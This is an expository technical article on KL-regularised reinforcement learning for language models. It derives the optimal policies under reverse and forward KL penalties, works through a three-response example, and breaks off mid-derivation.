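# KL-regularised policy optimisation: the policies that reverse and forward KL penalties produce

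## The objective: a fixed reward, a reference model and two KL penalties

KL-regularised policy optimisation trains a language model by reinforcement learning. Training aims to maximise the average score of the model's responses minus a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before training. The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers use the method to make models follow human preferences and, more recently, to improve them at mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers a program can check.

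The KL divergence between two distributions depends on their order, so there are two possible penalties, and they produce different trained models. In practice, most training uses the reverse KL penalty. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the most popular choice in training on human preferences as of 2026. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it the standard for training on checkable tasks, where they think researchers have neglected the alternatives.

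### Policies and rewards

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a response gives the probability of the whole response. For each prompt x, the model therefore defines a distribution π(y|x) over responses y, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues treated a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters as a policy. They trained one copy and kept another unchanged as the reference policy, π_ref.

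Theoretical work usually treats a complete response as one action with one score, as *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does. Such work also usually assumes a finite set of responses, each with positive probability under π_ref. When one prompt is enough, we can omit x and write the policy as π(y).

The score is the reward, r(x, y), and it can come from people or from a program. People are poor at giving consistent absolute scores to text, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials, but they can say which of several responses they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects such choices to scores:

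P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half of their comparisons. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected more than 64,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and fitted a reward model to them. They took a language model already trained to summarise, added a layer that outputs a single number, and adjusted the parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the formula above. Statistically, this is logistic regression on reward differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. The book also points out that adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted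 preferences. The data therefore can't determine the constant, and Stiennon and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

A learned reward is an estimate from noisy data. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and their hired labellers agreed with the researchers on about 77%. The formula can represent disagreement as a probability near one half, but it cannot recover a distinction that the labellers never made.

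Developers normally freeze the reward model once they have fitted it, and then train only the policy. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons during training and refitting the reward model 19 times. On the Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time, but on simpler tasks of writing in a given style, refitting made little difference. The mathematics of the two penalties assumes a fixed reward, so it also applies to each period between refits.

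A verifiable reward does not require fitting a reward model. A program checks the final answer or runs the code, and the response scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Because all correct responses get the same reward, the reward does not determine which of them the model should prefer. Any preference the trained policy has among them must come from somewhere else, most likely the reference policy.

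### Why training includes a penalty

Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or divides it in any way among responses that tie for the highest. This is usually a problem, because the reward doesn't capture everything that matters and one good answer per prompt isn't enough.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for their penalty. First, it keeps some variety in the responses. Second, it keeps the policy near the kind of text that people compared, since a reward model fitted to ordinary samples may give meaningless scores to strange ones. Third, in their style tasks it was part of the task's definition, because labellers judged only the style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. This third reason does not depend on estimation error in the reward. In one experiment the reward was a known function,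 a classifier of positive and negative product reviews, so it had no estimation error. Letting the policy move further from the reference still raised the scores but made the text less natural, because the classifier did not measure naturalness.

Lambert lists signs that a run has gone too far: repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer.

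The case for a KL penalty is weaker, or at least different, when rewards are verifiable. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, say that the penalty limits reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward) in preference training, and helps to preserve the base model's existing abilities in training on reasoning tasks. Some recent methods drop the penalty to leave more room for exploration. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that dropping it raises the risk of forgetting, but that a penalty on the whole response distribution holds back learning because it ties the policy to the reference model's mistakes as well as its skills.

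### The KL divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)·log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over responses drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

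Suppose a prompt admits only the answers "yes" and "no". The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and training has moved the policy to 0.5 and 0.5. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511,

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

Swapping the arguments changes how the divergence ranks policies, so no rescaling of one divergence reproduces the other. A second policy shows this. If training pushes the other way, to 0.999 for "yes" and 0.001 for "no", KL(π‖π_ref) is only 0.100, a fifth of its earlier value, while KL(π_ref‖π) is 0.367, almost exactly what it was before. If "no" disappears altogether, KL(π‖π_ref) rises only to 0.105, but KL(π_ref‖π) becomes infinite.

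### The two objectives

Putting the reward and the penalty together gives two objectives to maximise:

- with the reverse KL penalty, E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref);
- with the forward KL penalty, E_π[r] − β·KL(π_ref‖π).

Here E_π[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy, and β > 0 is the penalty strength. The reward term is the same in both objectives. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) sets out both objectives, writing 1/γ where most papers write β.

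The reverse penalty is an average over the policy's own responses. It is large when the policy often produces responses that are very unlikely under the reference. A response that the policy has stopped producing has no weight in that average, so dropping it adds little to the penalty beyond the effect of moving its probability to other responses.

The forward penalty averages over the reference policy's responses and is large when the trained policy has become unlikely to produce them. New behaviour barely affects it except by taking probability away from those responses. Suppose the reference policy produces a piece of gibberish once in a million responses, and the trained policy produces it half the time, with the probability of every other response halved. The reverse KL is then about 6.2 nats, while the forward KL is about 0.69 nats, almost all of it from halving the other responses.

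The difference also affects what a training program has to sample. Under the reverse penalty, a program can draw a response from the policy and subtract β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from its reward, as both Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues did. The forward penalty is naturally an average over responses from the reference policy. Apart from a constant, it equals −β times the average of log π(y) over those responses, so reducing it means making them more likely under the policy being trained. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which measures drift from the previous version of the policy instead of a fixed reference, notes that with the reward at zero, the forward objective is ordinary maximum-likelihood training on that earlier policy's samples.

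For both objectives, adding a constant to every reward changes every policy's objective by the same amount, so the best policy does not depend on the offset that Bradley–Terry data leave undetermined. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, again for both objectives. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the reward, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a variance of 1 to keep that scale consistent. Even so, runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference model, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the KL at a chosen value.

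Both penalties are f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(w(y)) over responses y drawn from π_ref, where w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) is the probability ratio and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(w) = w log w gives the reverse KL penalty, and setting f(w) = −log w gives the forward one.

### Two meanings of "forward" and "reverse"

The terms "forward KL" and "reverse KL" are also used for fitting a policy to a target distribution. A forward fit minimises KL(target‖π) and a reverse fit minimises KL(π‖target). *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021), for example, compares the two directions for a target that favours actions with high estimated value. Confusing this use with KL penalties leads to wrong predictions, because the target in such work already has the reward built into it, while the reference policy in a penalty is the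 policy that training started from and does not.

Lambert's chapter on regularisation contains both uses. Its penalty is a reverse KL to the reference model, and a few pages later it describes supervised fine-tuning as a forward KL fit to the distribution of the training data.

The well-known labels "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" describe ways of fitting a distribution to a target. A forward KL fit is mode-covering because it spreads probability over every region where the target has some, and a reverse KL fit is mode-seeking because it can concentrate on one region and leave out the rest. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) applies the same labels to the penalties, which is reasonable if the modes are those of the reference policy. But a forward penalty does not necessarily make a policy cover all the high-reward responses. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode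 Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show that maximising reward under a forward KL penalty is not a forward KL fit, and they warn against applying intuitions about one to the other.

From here on, "forward" and "reverse" refer to the penalty unless the word "fit" appears. Statistical tables of f-divergences often use the opposite labels from this literature, listing w log w as "KL" and −log w as "reverse KL".

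### A running example

Three responses are enough to show most of what separates the penalties. Call them A, B and C, with

π_ref = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and r = (0, 0.5, 1).

The reference policy mostly gives the worst response and rarely the best, and its average reward is 0.25. If the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry fit, people would prefer C to A in 73% of comparisons and C to B in 62%, so the differences in quality are moderate. The table compares the reference with three other policies.

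| Policy (A, B, C) | Average reward | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the reference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.65 | 0.585 | 0.498 |
| (0.01, 0.3, 0.69) | 0.84 | 1.292 | 2.263 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.303 | infinite |

Between the second row and the third, response A goes from uncommon to very rare. The reverse KL roughly doubles and the forward KL more than quadruples, even though A is the response with no reward. The forward penalty depends on how often the reference policy gives A, regardless of A's reward.

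With β = 0.5, the second policy is the best of the four under either objective. With β = 0.1, the policy that always answers C is best under the reverse penalty, at 1 − 0.230 = 0.770. The forward penalty rules out that policy for any β > 0, and at β = 0.1 the policy in the third row is best, at 0.614. None of these four is the true optimum, which is an exponential reweighting of π_ref for the reverse penalty and has a different form for the forward penalty.

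## The reverse KL penalty gives an exponentially reweighted reference

Under the reverse KL penalty, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The optimal policy's probability for each response y is the reference probability times exp(r(y)/β), divided by Z, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities sum to one. In the running example with β = 0.5, the multipliers for A, B and C are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) by these gives (0.6, 0.815, 0.739), and dividing by Z = 2.154 gives (0.279, 0.379, 0.343). With β = 0.1, the multipliers are 1, 148 and 22,026, and the policy is about (0.0003, 0.020, 0.980).

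Physicists call distributions of this form Gibbs distributions, so π* is the Gibbs policy.

### Why this policy is the optimum

Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so we can write them as one:

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Taking logarithms in the definition of π* and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. When we substitute this for r(y), the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

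E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Z depends on the reference, the rewards and β, but not on π, so the only way to raise the objective is to reduce KL(π‖π*). By Gibbs' inequality, this divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the unique optimum, and the objective's maximum value is β·log Z.

KL(π‖π*) is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for any positive t, with equality only at t = 1. If we set t = π*(y)/π(y) and average over π, we get −KL(π‖π*) ≤ Σ π*(y) − Σ π(y), where both sums run over the responses that π can produce. The second sum is 1 and the first is at most 1, so the right-hand side is at most zero.

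Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, call the identity remarkable and say they had not found it in the literature on this kind of reinforcement learning. But the appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training a policy directly from human comparisons, had already used the same equation, divided by −β, to derive the Gibbs policy.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, instead sets the derivative of the objective to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, and finds that log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. This only locates a stationary point, so the proof also needs the objective to be strictly concave, which rules out a second optimum. The method is less direct, but it also works for the forward KL penalty.

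The identity also gives the amount by which any other policy falls short of the optimum. The previous section's policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) scores 0.358 at β = 0.5, while the optimum scores β·log Z = 0.384. The difference, 0.026, equals β·KL(π‖π*). A real network may be unable to represent π* exactly, especially since it uses the same parameters for every prompt. The best it can then do is minimise the average shortfall over prompts. Training with a reverse KL penalty is therefore a reverse fit, in the sense introduced earlier, to the Gibbs policy.

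### The variational principle behind it

The result is much older than language models. With h = r/β, it is a case of the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula,

log E_ref[exp(h)] = max over π of (E_π[h] − KL(π‖π_ref)),

where E_ref is an average over responses from the reference. Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan developed the formula in the 1970s in their work on the probabilities of rare events. The Gibbs variational principle in physics is an earlier version. A system at a fixed temperature settles into the distribution that minimises its average energy minus the temperature times the entropy, and that distribution gives each state a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). In language model training, the negative of the reward plays the part of the energy and β the part of the temperature.

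Fan traces the formula's use in reinforcement learning to work that treats control as probabilistic inference and to relative entropy policy search, a 2010 method that sets a hard limit on the KL divergence of each update instead of subtracting a penalty. Its solution is also an exponential reweighting, but the limit determines the temperature. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that Jaques and colleagues called the penalised version "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017 and "KL-control" in 2019.

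*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that KL regularisation generalises entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for being random. If π_ref gives N responses equal probability, KL(π‖π_ref) is log N minus the entropy of π, so the penalty becomes an entropy bonus. A uniform reference would be useless for language because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish.

### What the penalty strength controls

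The table shows the Gibbs policy for the running example at several values of β.

| β | Policy (A, B, C) | Average reward | Reverse KL | Objective, β·log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | (0.439, 0.362, 0.199) | 0.380 | 0.068 | 0.312 |
| 0.5 | (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | 0.532 | 0.297 | 0.384 |
| 0.1 | (0.0003, 0.020, 0.980) | 0.990 | 2.181 | 0.772 |
| near 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.303 | 1 |

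As β grows, every multiplier approaches 1 and the policy approaches the reference. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. Cohen and colleagues point out that β·log Z approaches the reference policy's average reward in the first limit and the maximum reward in the second.

If several responses tie for the maximum reward, the limiting policy keeps all of them in the proportions they had under the reference. With verifiable rewards, the Gibbs policy therefore approaches the reference policy restricted to correct responses, whereas with no penalty any division of probability among the correct responses is equally good. Non-degenerate optima thus exist without a penalty when rewards are tied, although the objective doesn't favour them over degenerate ones. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case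 when it calls KL regularisation a prerequisite for non-degenerate optimal policies.

Between the extremes, the average reward changes at a rate with a simple formula. Differentiating log Z with respect to 1/β gives the average reward under π*, and differentiating again gives

dE[r]/d(1/β) = Var(r),

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward among the Gibbs policy's own responses. A variance can't be negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the average reward. The gain is largest while the policy still produces a mixture of good and bad responses. In the example the variance is 0.113 under the reference, 0.154 at β = 0.5 and 0.005 at β = 0.1, by which point there is little left to gain.

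As 1/β increases, the optimal policy's average reward rises at a rate of Var(r), and its KL divergence from the reference rises at a rate of Var(r)/β, where the variance is taken under the optimal policy. Dividing the second rate by the first shows that, at the optimum, a small increase in average reward adds 1/β nats of divergence per unit of reward. This is probably the most useful interpretation of β, because it tells us how much divergence the policy will accept for a little more reward.

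Korbak and colleagues report that Bai and colleagues (2022) found average reward to be roughly linear in the square root of the KL divergence throughout preference training, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues say their own theory doesn't explain. The two rates partly explain it. If the variance stayed constant as β fell, the reward gained would be Var(r)/β and the divergence would be Var(r)/(2β²), so the gain would equal √(2·Var(r)·KL). This matches the square-root relationship, at least near the reference. The explanation is only partial because the variance does change and a policy in the middle of training need not be the Gibbs policy for any β.

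### Odds, offsets and repeated training

For any two responses a and b, the normaliser cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

The odds between two responses depend only on β and on those responses' rewards and reference probabilities, a property that *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* uses to study diversity. In the running example at β = 0.5, the log-odds of C against A are log(0.1/0.6) + 2 = 0.21, so C is 1.23 times as likely as A. If B's reward rose from 0.5 to 1, B would become more likely and A and C less likely, but C would still be 1.23 times as likely as A.

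The formula contains only reward differences, so the offset that Bradley–Terry data leave undetermined doesn't affect the policy. The offset does change Z, so its value means little unless we know how the rewards were centred.

Reweighting can also be done in stages, because exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b). In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) first train a model for helpfulness, then use the result as the reference when training for safety. If both stages reach their optima, the final policy is the same as from a single run on a weighted sum of the two rewards, and the order of the stages doesn't matter. The theorem covers only the reverse KL penalty, since the proof relies on this property of exponentials.

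By the same algebra, developers who periodically replace the reference with the current policy weaken the overall penalty, even if each round looks conservative. Two full rounds of training on the same reward, each with penalty strength β and the second using the result of the first as its reference, give the Gibbs policy for β/2 relative to the original reference. Ten rounds give the Gibbs policy for β/10.

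### Responses that the reference never gives

If π_ref(y) = 0, then π*(y) = 0, whatever the reward. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) make the same point about a recent algorithm whose target exponentially reweights a frozen reference. They say the algorithm can keep or reweight the kinds of response the reference already gives, but can't add new ones.

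Language models normally give every token some positive probability, so the reweighting can amplify even rare responses. With rewards of 0 and 1, it multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β), which is 22,026 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the Gibbs policy solves it only about 2% of the time. At β = 0.001, a value that *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes as common, the factor has more than 400 digits, and the penalty no longer limits any response that the reference could plausibly produce. The remaining obstacle is finding a correct response during training.

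### From whole responses to single tokens

The Gibbs policy describes whole responses, but a language model picks one token at a time. To connect the two, let s be the prompt and the tokens written so far, and define its soft value as

V(s) = β·log E_ref[exp(r(y)/β) | s],

where the average covers the ways in which the reference policy might complete s. For the prompt alone, V is β·log Z. For a finished response it is just the reward.

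Now add up the Gibbs probabilities of all the responses that begin with s. The total is the reference probability of that beginning times exp(V(s)/β)/Z. Dividing the total for s followed by token a by the total for s gives the probability of the next token:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·exp((V(s,a) − V(s))/β).

The distribution over each next token is therefore also a Gibbs policy, with the soft value after the token in place of the reward. When we multiply these probabilities along a response, the intermediate soft values cancel, leaving the original formula.

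The soft value differs from the average reward the reference policy would go on to earn. Suppose the first token of an answer commits the model to either a safe or a risky approach, and the reference picks each half the time. The safe approach always earns 0.5. The risky one earns 1 in 40% of the reference's attempts and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.4. At β = 0.1, the soft values are 0.5 for the safe approach and 0.908 for the risky one, and the Gibbs policy takes the risky one 98% of the time. It favours the risky approach because it also makes better choices later on, so it usually completes that approach successfully. Using the average rewards in place of the soft values would lower the figure to 27%.

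Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, identify this mistake in two earlier methods that steer a model with the reference policy's average future reward. Their method trains a small model to predict the distribution of final rewards, computes soft values from it, and uses them to adjust the reference's token probabilities without changing its weights. A value model with 1 billion parameters could steer a language model with 70 billion. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method reached higher accuracy than the two earlier ones with a smaller divergence from the reference. In a path-finding task, however, one of the earlier methods did about as well. This may be because, with rewards of 0 and 1, average and soft values rank the possible next tokens in the same order and differ only in how strongly they favour the better ones.

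The simple formula for V requires each token to have a deterministic outcome. This is true for plain text, where each token is simply added to the text, but not when the model consults a search engine or waits for a user's reply, because the policy doesn't control what comes back. The more general equations that Zhou and colleagues start from take an ordinary average over outcomes outside the model's control and an exponential average only over the model's own choices. Reweighting entire conversations by exp(r/β) would in effect assume that the model could also make high-reward user replies to the same message more likely.

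*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) rearranges the same equations by adding β times the reference's log-probability of each token to that token's value. The policy is then a softmax of the resulting values divided by β, and language models already use a softmax to turn their raw outputs into probabilities. The paper concludes that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward. This shows how flexible token-level rewards are, but it holds for bad models too, so it isn't evidence of a model's quality.

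Cohen and colleagues use the connection to save memory. At the optimum, β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for a token equals the change in soft value when the model writes it. So their method computes value estimates from the policy's probabilities and needs no separate value network. It still needs the soft value of each prompt, which they estimate before training.

### Why the normaliser is hard to compute

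Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so the sum can't be computed exactly in practice. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) says exact computation is often infeasible, and *Direct Preference Optimization* says even estimating Z takes a lot of computation.

Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference, so sampling is an obvious way to estimate it. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does this by drawing several reference responses per prompt, mainly for rewards of 0 and 1, and argues that under realistic conditions the bias and variance stay well under control. With such rewards the problem becomes much simpler, because

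Z = 1 + p·(exp(1/β) − 1),

where p is the reference policy's success rate on the prompt. Instead of a sum over 10^470 responses, we need one proportion.

The estimate is still unreliable for hard prompts. If p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the true value of β·log Z is 0.314, but there is a 99% chance that all eight samples fail and give an estimate of zero. With graded rewards, a few rare, high-scoring responses can dominate the average in the same way.

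Ordinary training doesn't require computing the normaliser Z, because β·log Z is a constant in the objective and doesn't affect which policy is best. Methods that compare two responses to the same prompt don't require it either, because Z cancels.

### The Bayesian reading and its critics

Korbak and colleagues interpret the Gibbs formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood, and the Gibbs policy is the posterior. The likelihood here has to be a probability, so no reward can be above zero. We can ensure this by subtracting the highest reward from every reward, which doesn't change the policy. Then, if each response sampled from the reference passes a test with probability exp(r(y)/β), the Gibbs policy is the distribution of the responses that pass.

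Taken literally, this is a way to sample from the Gibbs policy without training. We draw a response from the reference, keep it with that probability, and otherwise draw again. In the running example this takes 3.4 draws on average at β = 0.5 and 9.8 at β = 0.1. Korbak and colleagues stress that filtering and fine-tuning can be two ways of approximating the same posterior. A developer can therefore ask separately whether the target distribution is right and whether training has come close to it, which seems to be the most practical benefit of their view.

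They also claim, more strongly, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward with no KL term makes a model degenerate, while some methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well, so fitting a target must explain the success. The evidence suggests that the target matters more than the algorithm. But under the identity for the reverse KL penalty, maximising the penalised reward and fitting the target rank all policies in the same order, so no experiment on this objective could favour one description over the other.

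The likelihood is also less informative than the Bayesian vocabulary suggests, because it depends on β, which the developer chooses. In ordinary statistics it comes from a model of how the data arose. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which adopts the Bayesian reading, treats the penalty strength as setting the size of the update. A strong penalty gives a modest update, and a very weak one amounts to treating the evidence as certain. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings. In the running example, the posterior at β = 0.1 gives C a probability of 98%, although people would prefer C to B in only 62% of comparisons. The 98% mostly reflects the choice of β, so it doesn't measure confidence that C is the best response.

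In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu argue that a popular way of treating reinforcement learning as inference neglects what an agent's actions will teach it, which the agent has to consider when it doesn't know how its environment works. This objection doesn't affect the Gibbs formula for a fixed reward and plain text. It applies more to training, where the policy has to discover which responses score well.

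A more basic objection is that people often don't want a distribution at all. Someone who asks for the shortest route through a maze wants that route, not a random choice among several short ones. Critics say that if variety is valuable, the reward should account for it. For example, a user who takes ten samples could reward each for solving the problem given that the others failed. They see no particular reason why staying close to web text should produce the right kind of variety. On this view, the KL penalty helps maintain exploration and keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, but a better reward would make it unnecessary.

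Korbak and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They reply that even for tasks with one best output, a full distribution lets us measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor. For example, sampling many chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer improves question answering. The reply is only partly convincing, because the user in that example still wants one answer and the distribution is a means of finding it.

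A better defence is that rewards are imperfect and the reference contains information that they lack. Human text reflects a great deal about what people value and how they reason. If the policy stays near the reference, the reward only has to be accurate on similar text, which is easier than being accurate on every possible string. For a developer who wants a model that predicts well, conditioning the reference on evidence is the goal, so staying close to the reference needs no further justification. Critics can accept most of this and still dispute whether the reference is worth preserving for its own sake or only until the reward is good enough to replace it, though the Gibbs formula is the same in both cases.

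## The forward KL penalty gives a different family of policies

Under the forward KL penalty, the best policy is

π_fwd(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is always larger than the highest reward, so λ − r(y) measures how far a response falls below a level that no response reaches. The smaller that distance, the more probability the response gains.

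In the running example with β = 0.5, λ is 1.104, and the distances for A, B and C are 1.104, 0.604 and 0.104. Multiplying the reference probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) by 0.5 and dividing by these distances gives the policy (0.272, 0.248, 0.480). With β = 0.1, λ is 1.0113 and the policy is about (0.059, 0.059, 0.882).

### Deriving the policy

Only part of KL(π_ref‖π) depends on the policy being trained. Apart from a constant, the objective is

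Σ π(y)·r(y) + β·Σ π_ref(y)·log π(y).

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures imitation, since it is largest when the policy gives the reference policy's responses exactly as often as the reference does. To keep the probabilities summing to one, we subtract λ·(Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ.

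The left-hand side is what the objective gains from a little more probability on y. It is the reward plus an imitation bonus that grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero. At the optimum, this gain equals λ for every response, because otherwise we could improve the policy by moving probability from a response with a smaller gain to one with a larger gain. The bonus is positive, so λ must exceed every reward. Solving for π(y) gives the formula above.

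The logarithm is strictly concave, so there is only one optimum. We can also calculate how far any other policy π falls short of it. With t(y) = π(y)/π_fwd(y), the shortfall is

β·Σ π_ref(y)·(t(y) − 1 − log t(y)),

which is never negative, by the same inequality (log t ≤ t − 1) that proved the Gibbs policy optimal. At β = 0.5, the policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) scores 0.401 and the optimum 0.417. Under the reverse penalty the shortfall was an average over the policy's own responses. Here it is an average over the reference's, so a proportional error matters most on responses that the reference gives often.

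### Finding λ

The probabilities sum to one when

Σ π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)) = 1/β.

The left-hand side grows without limit as λ falls towards the highest reward, r_max, and decreases steadily towards zero as λ rises. It therefore equals 1/β at exactly one value of λ above r_max. Any other roots lie below r_max and would make some probabilities negative.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, prove two bounds that narrow the search for λ when the policy chooses moves in a game. λ is at least r_max + β·π_ref(best response), because no probability can exceed one. It is at most r_max + β, because any larger value would make every denominator larger than β and the probabilities would sum to less than one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives the same upper bound for language models.

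The third bound comes from an identity that Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry of the Relative Entropy in the Regularization of Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove in a statistical setting. Multiplying the optimality condition by π(y) and adding up over responses gives

E[r] = λ − β,

where the average is over the forward-KL policy's responses. This average can't be lower than the reference policy's average reward, since otherwise the reference itself would score better on the objective. So λ is at least the mean reference reward plus β.

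In the running example at β = 0.5, the best response gives a lower bound of 1.05 on λ, the mean gives 0.75, and the upper bound is 1.5. At β = 1, the mean gives the better lower bound, 1.25 against 1.1. Bisection can then find λ to any accuracy by repeatedly halving the interval and keeping the half that contains the root. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, use Newton's method instead. They start from the lower bound, which guarantees convergence because the function is convex. For β = 0.5, the method goes from 1.05 to 1.077, 1.097, 1.1038 and 1.1042, and the last value is correct to four decimal places.

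This is easy with three responses or a few dozen legal moves. For a language model, the sum has as many terms as the one for Z. With rewards of 0 and 1, though, the equation is a quadratic that depends on the reference only through its success rate p:

λ = ½·(1 + β + √((1 − β)² + 4βp)).

Training by gradient steps doesn't require λ, just as it doesn't require Z.

### Comparison with the Gibbs policy

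The table sets the forward-KL policy beside the Gibbs policy at the same penalty strengths.

| β | λ | Forward-KL policy (A, B, C) | Average reward | Gibbs policy (A, B, C) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.409 | (0.426, 0.330, 0.244) | 0.409 | (0.439, 0.362, 0.199) | 0.380 |
| 0.5 | 1.104 | (0.272, 0.248, 0.480) | 0.604 | (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | 0.532 |
| 0.1 | 1.011 | (0.059, 0.059, 0.882) | 0.911 | (0.0003, 0.020, 0.980) | 0.990 |
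| 0.01 | 1.001 | (0.006, 0.006, 0.988) | 0.991 | (2×10⁻⁴³, 6×10⁻²², 1) | 1.000 |

At β = 0.5, response A, which has no reward, gets almost the same share under both policies, but the forward-KL policy gives more to the best response and less to the middling one. At β = 0.1, A's share is over 200 times larger under the forward penalty than under the reverse penalty. The policy with the higher average reward also changes between these rows, so neither penalty is stricter at every β.

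When the penalty is strong, the two policies nearly coincide. Expanding either formula for large β gives

w(y) ≈ 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β,

where w(y) is the probability ratio and r̄ is the mean reference reward. At β = 5, for example, the Gibbs policy is (0.569, 0.315, 0.116) and the forward-KL policy (0.569, 0.314, 0.117). The next term in the expansion is twice as large for the forward penalty, so the policies separate as β falls. An experiment with a strong penalty and small movements from the reference is therefore unlikely to detect any difference between the two directions.

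### A floor under every response

Because λ is at most r_max + β, every response keeps at least a fixed fraction of its reference probability:

π_fwd(y) ≥ β·π_ref(y)/(r_max − r_min + β),

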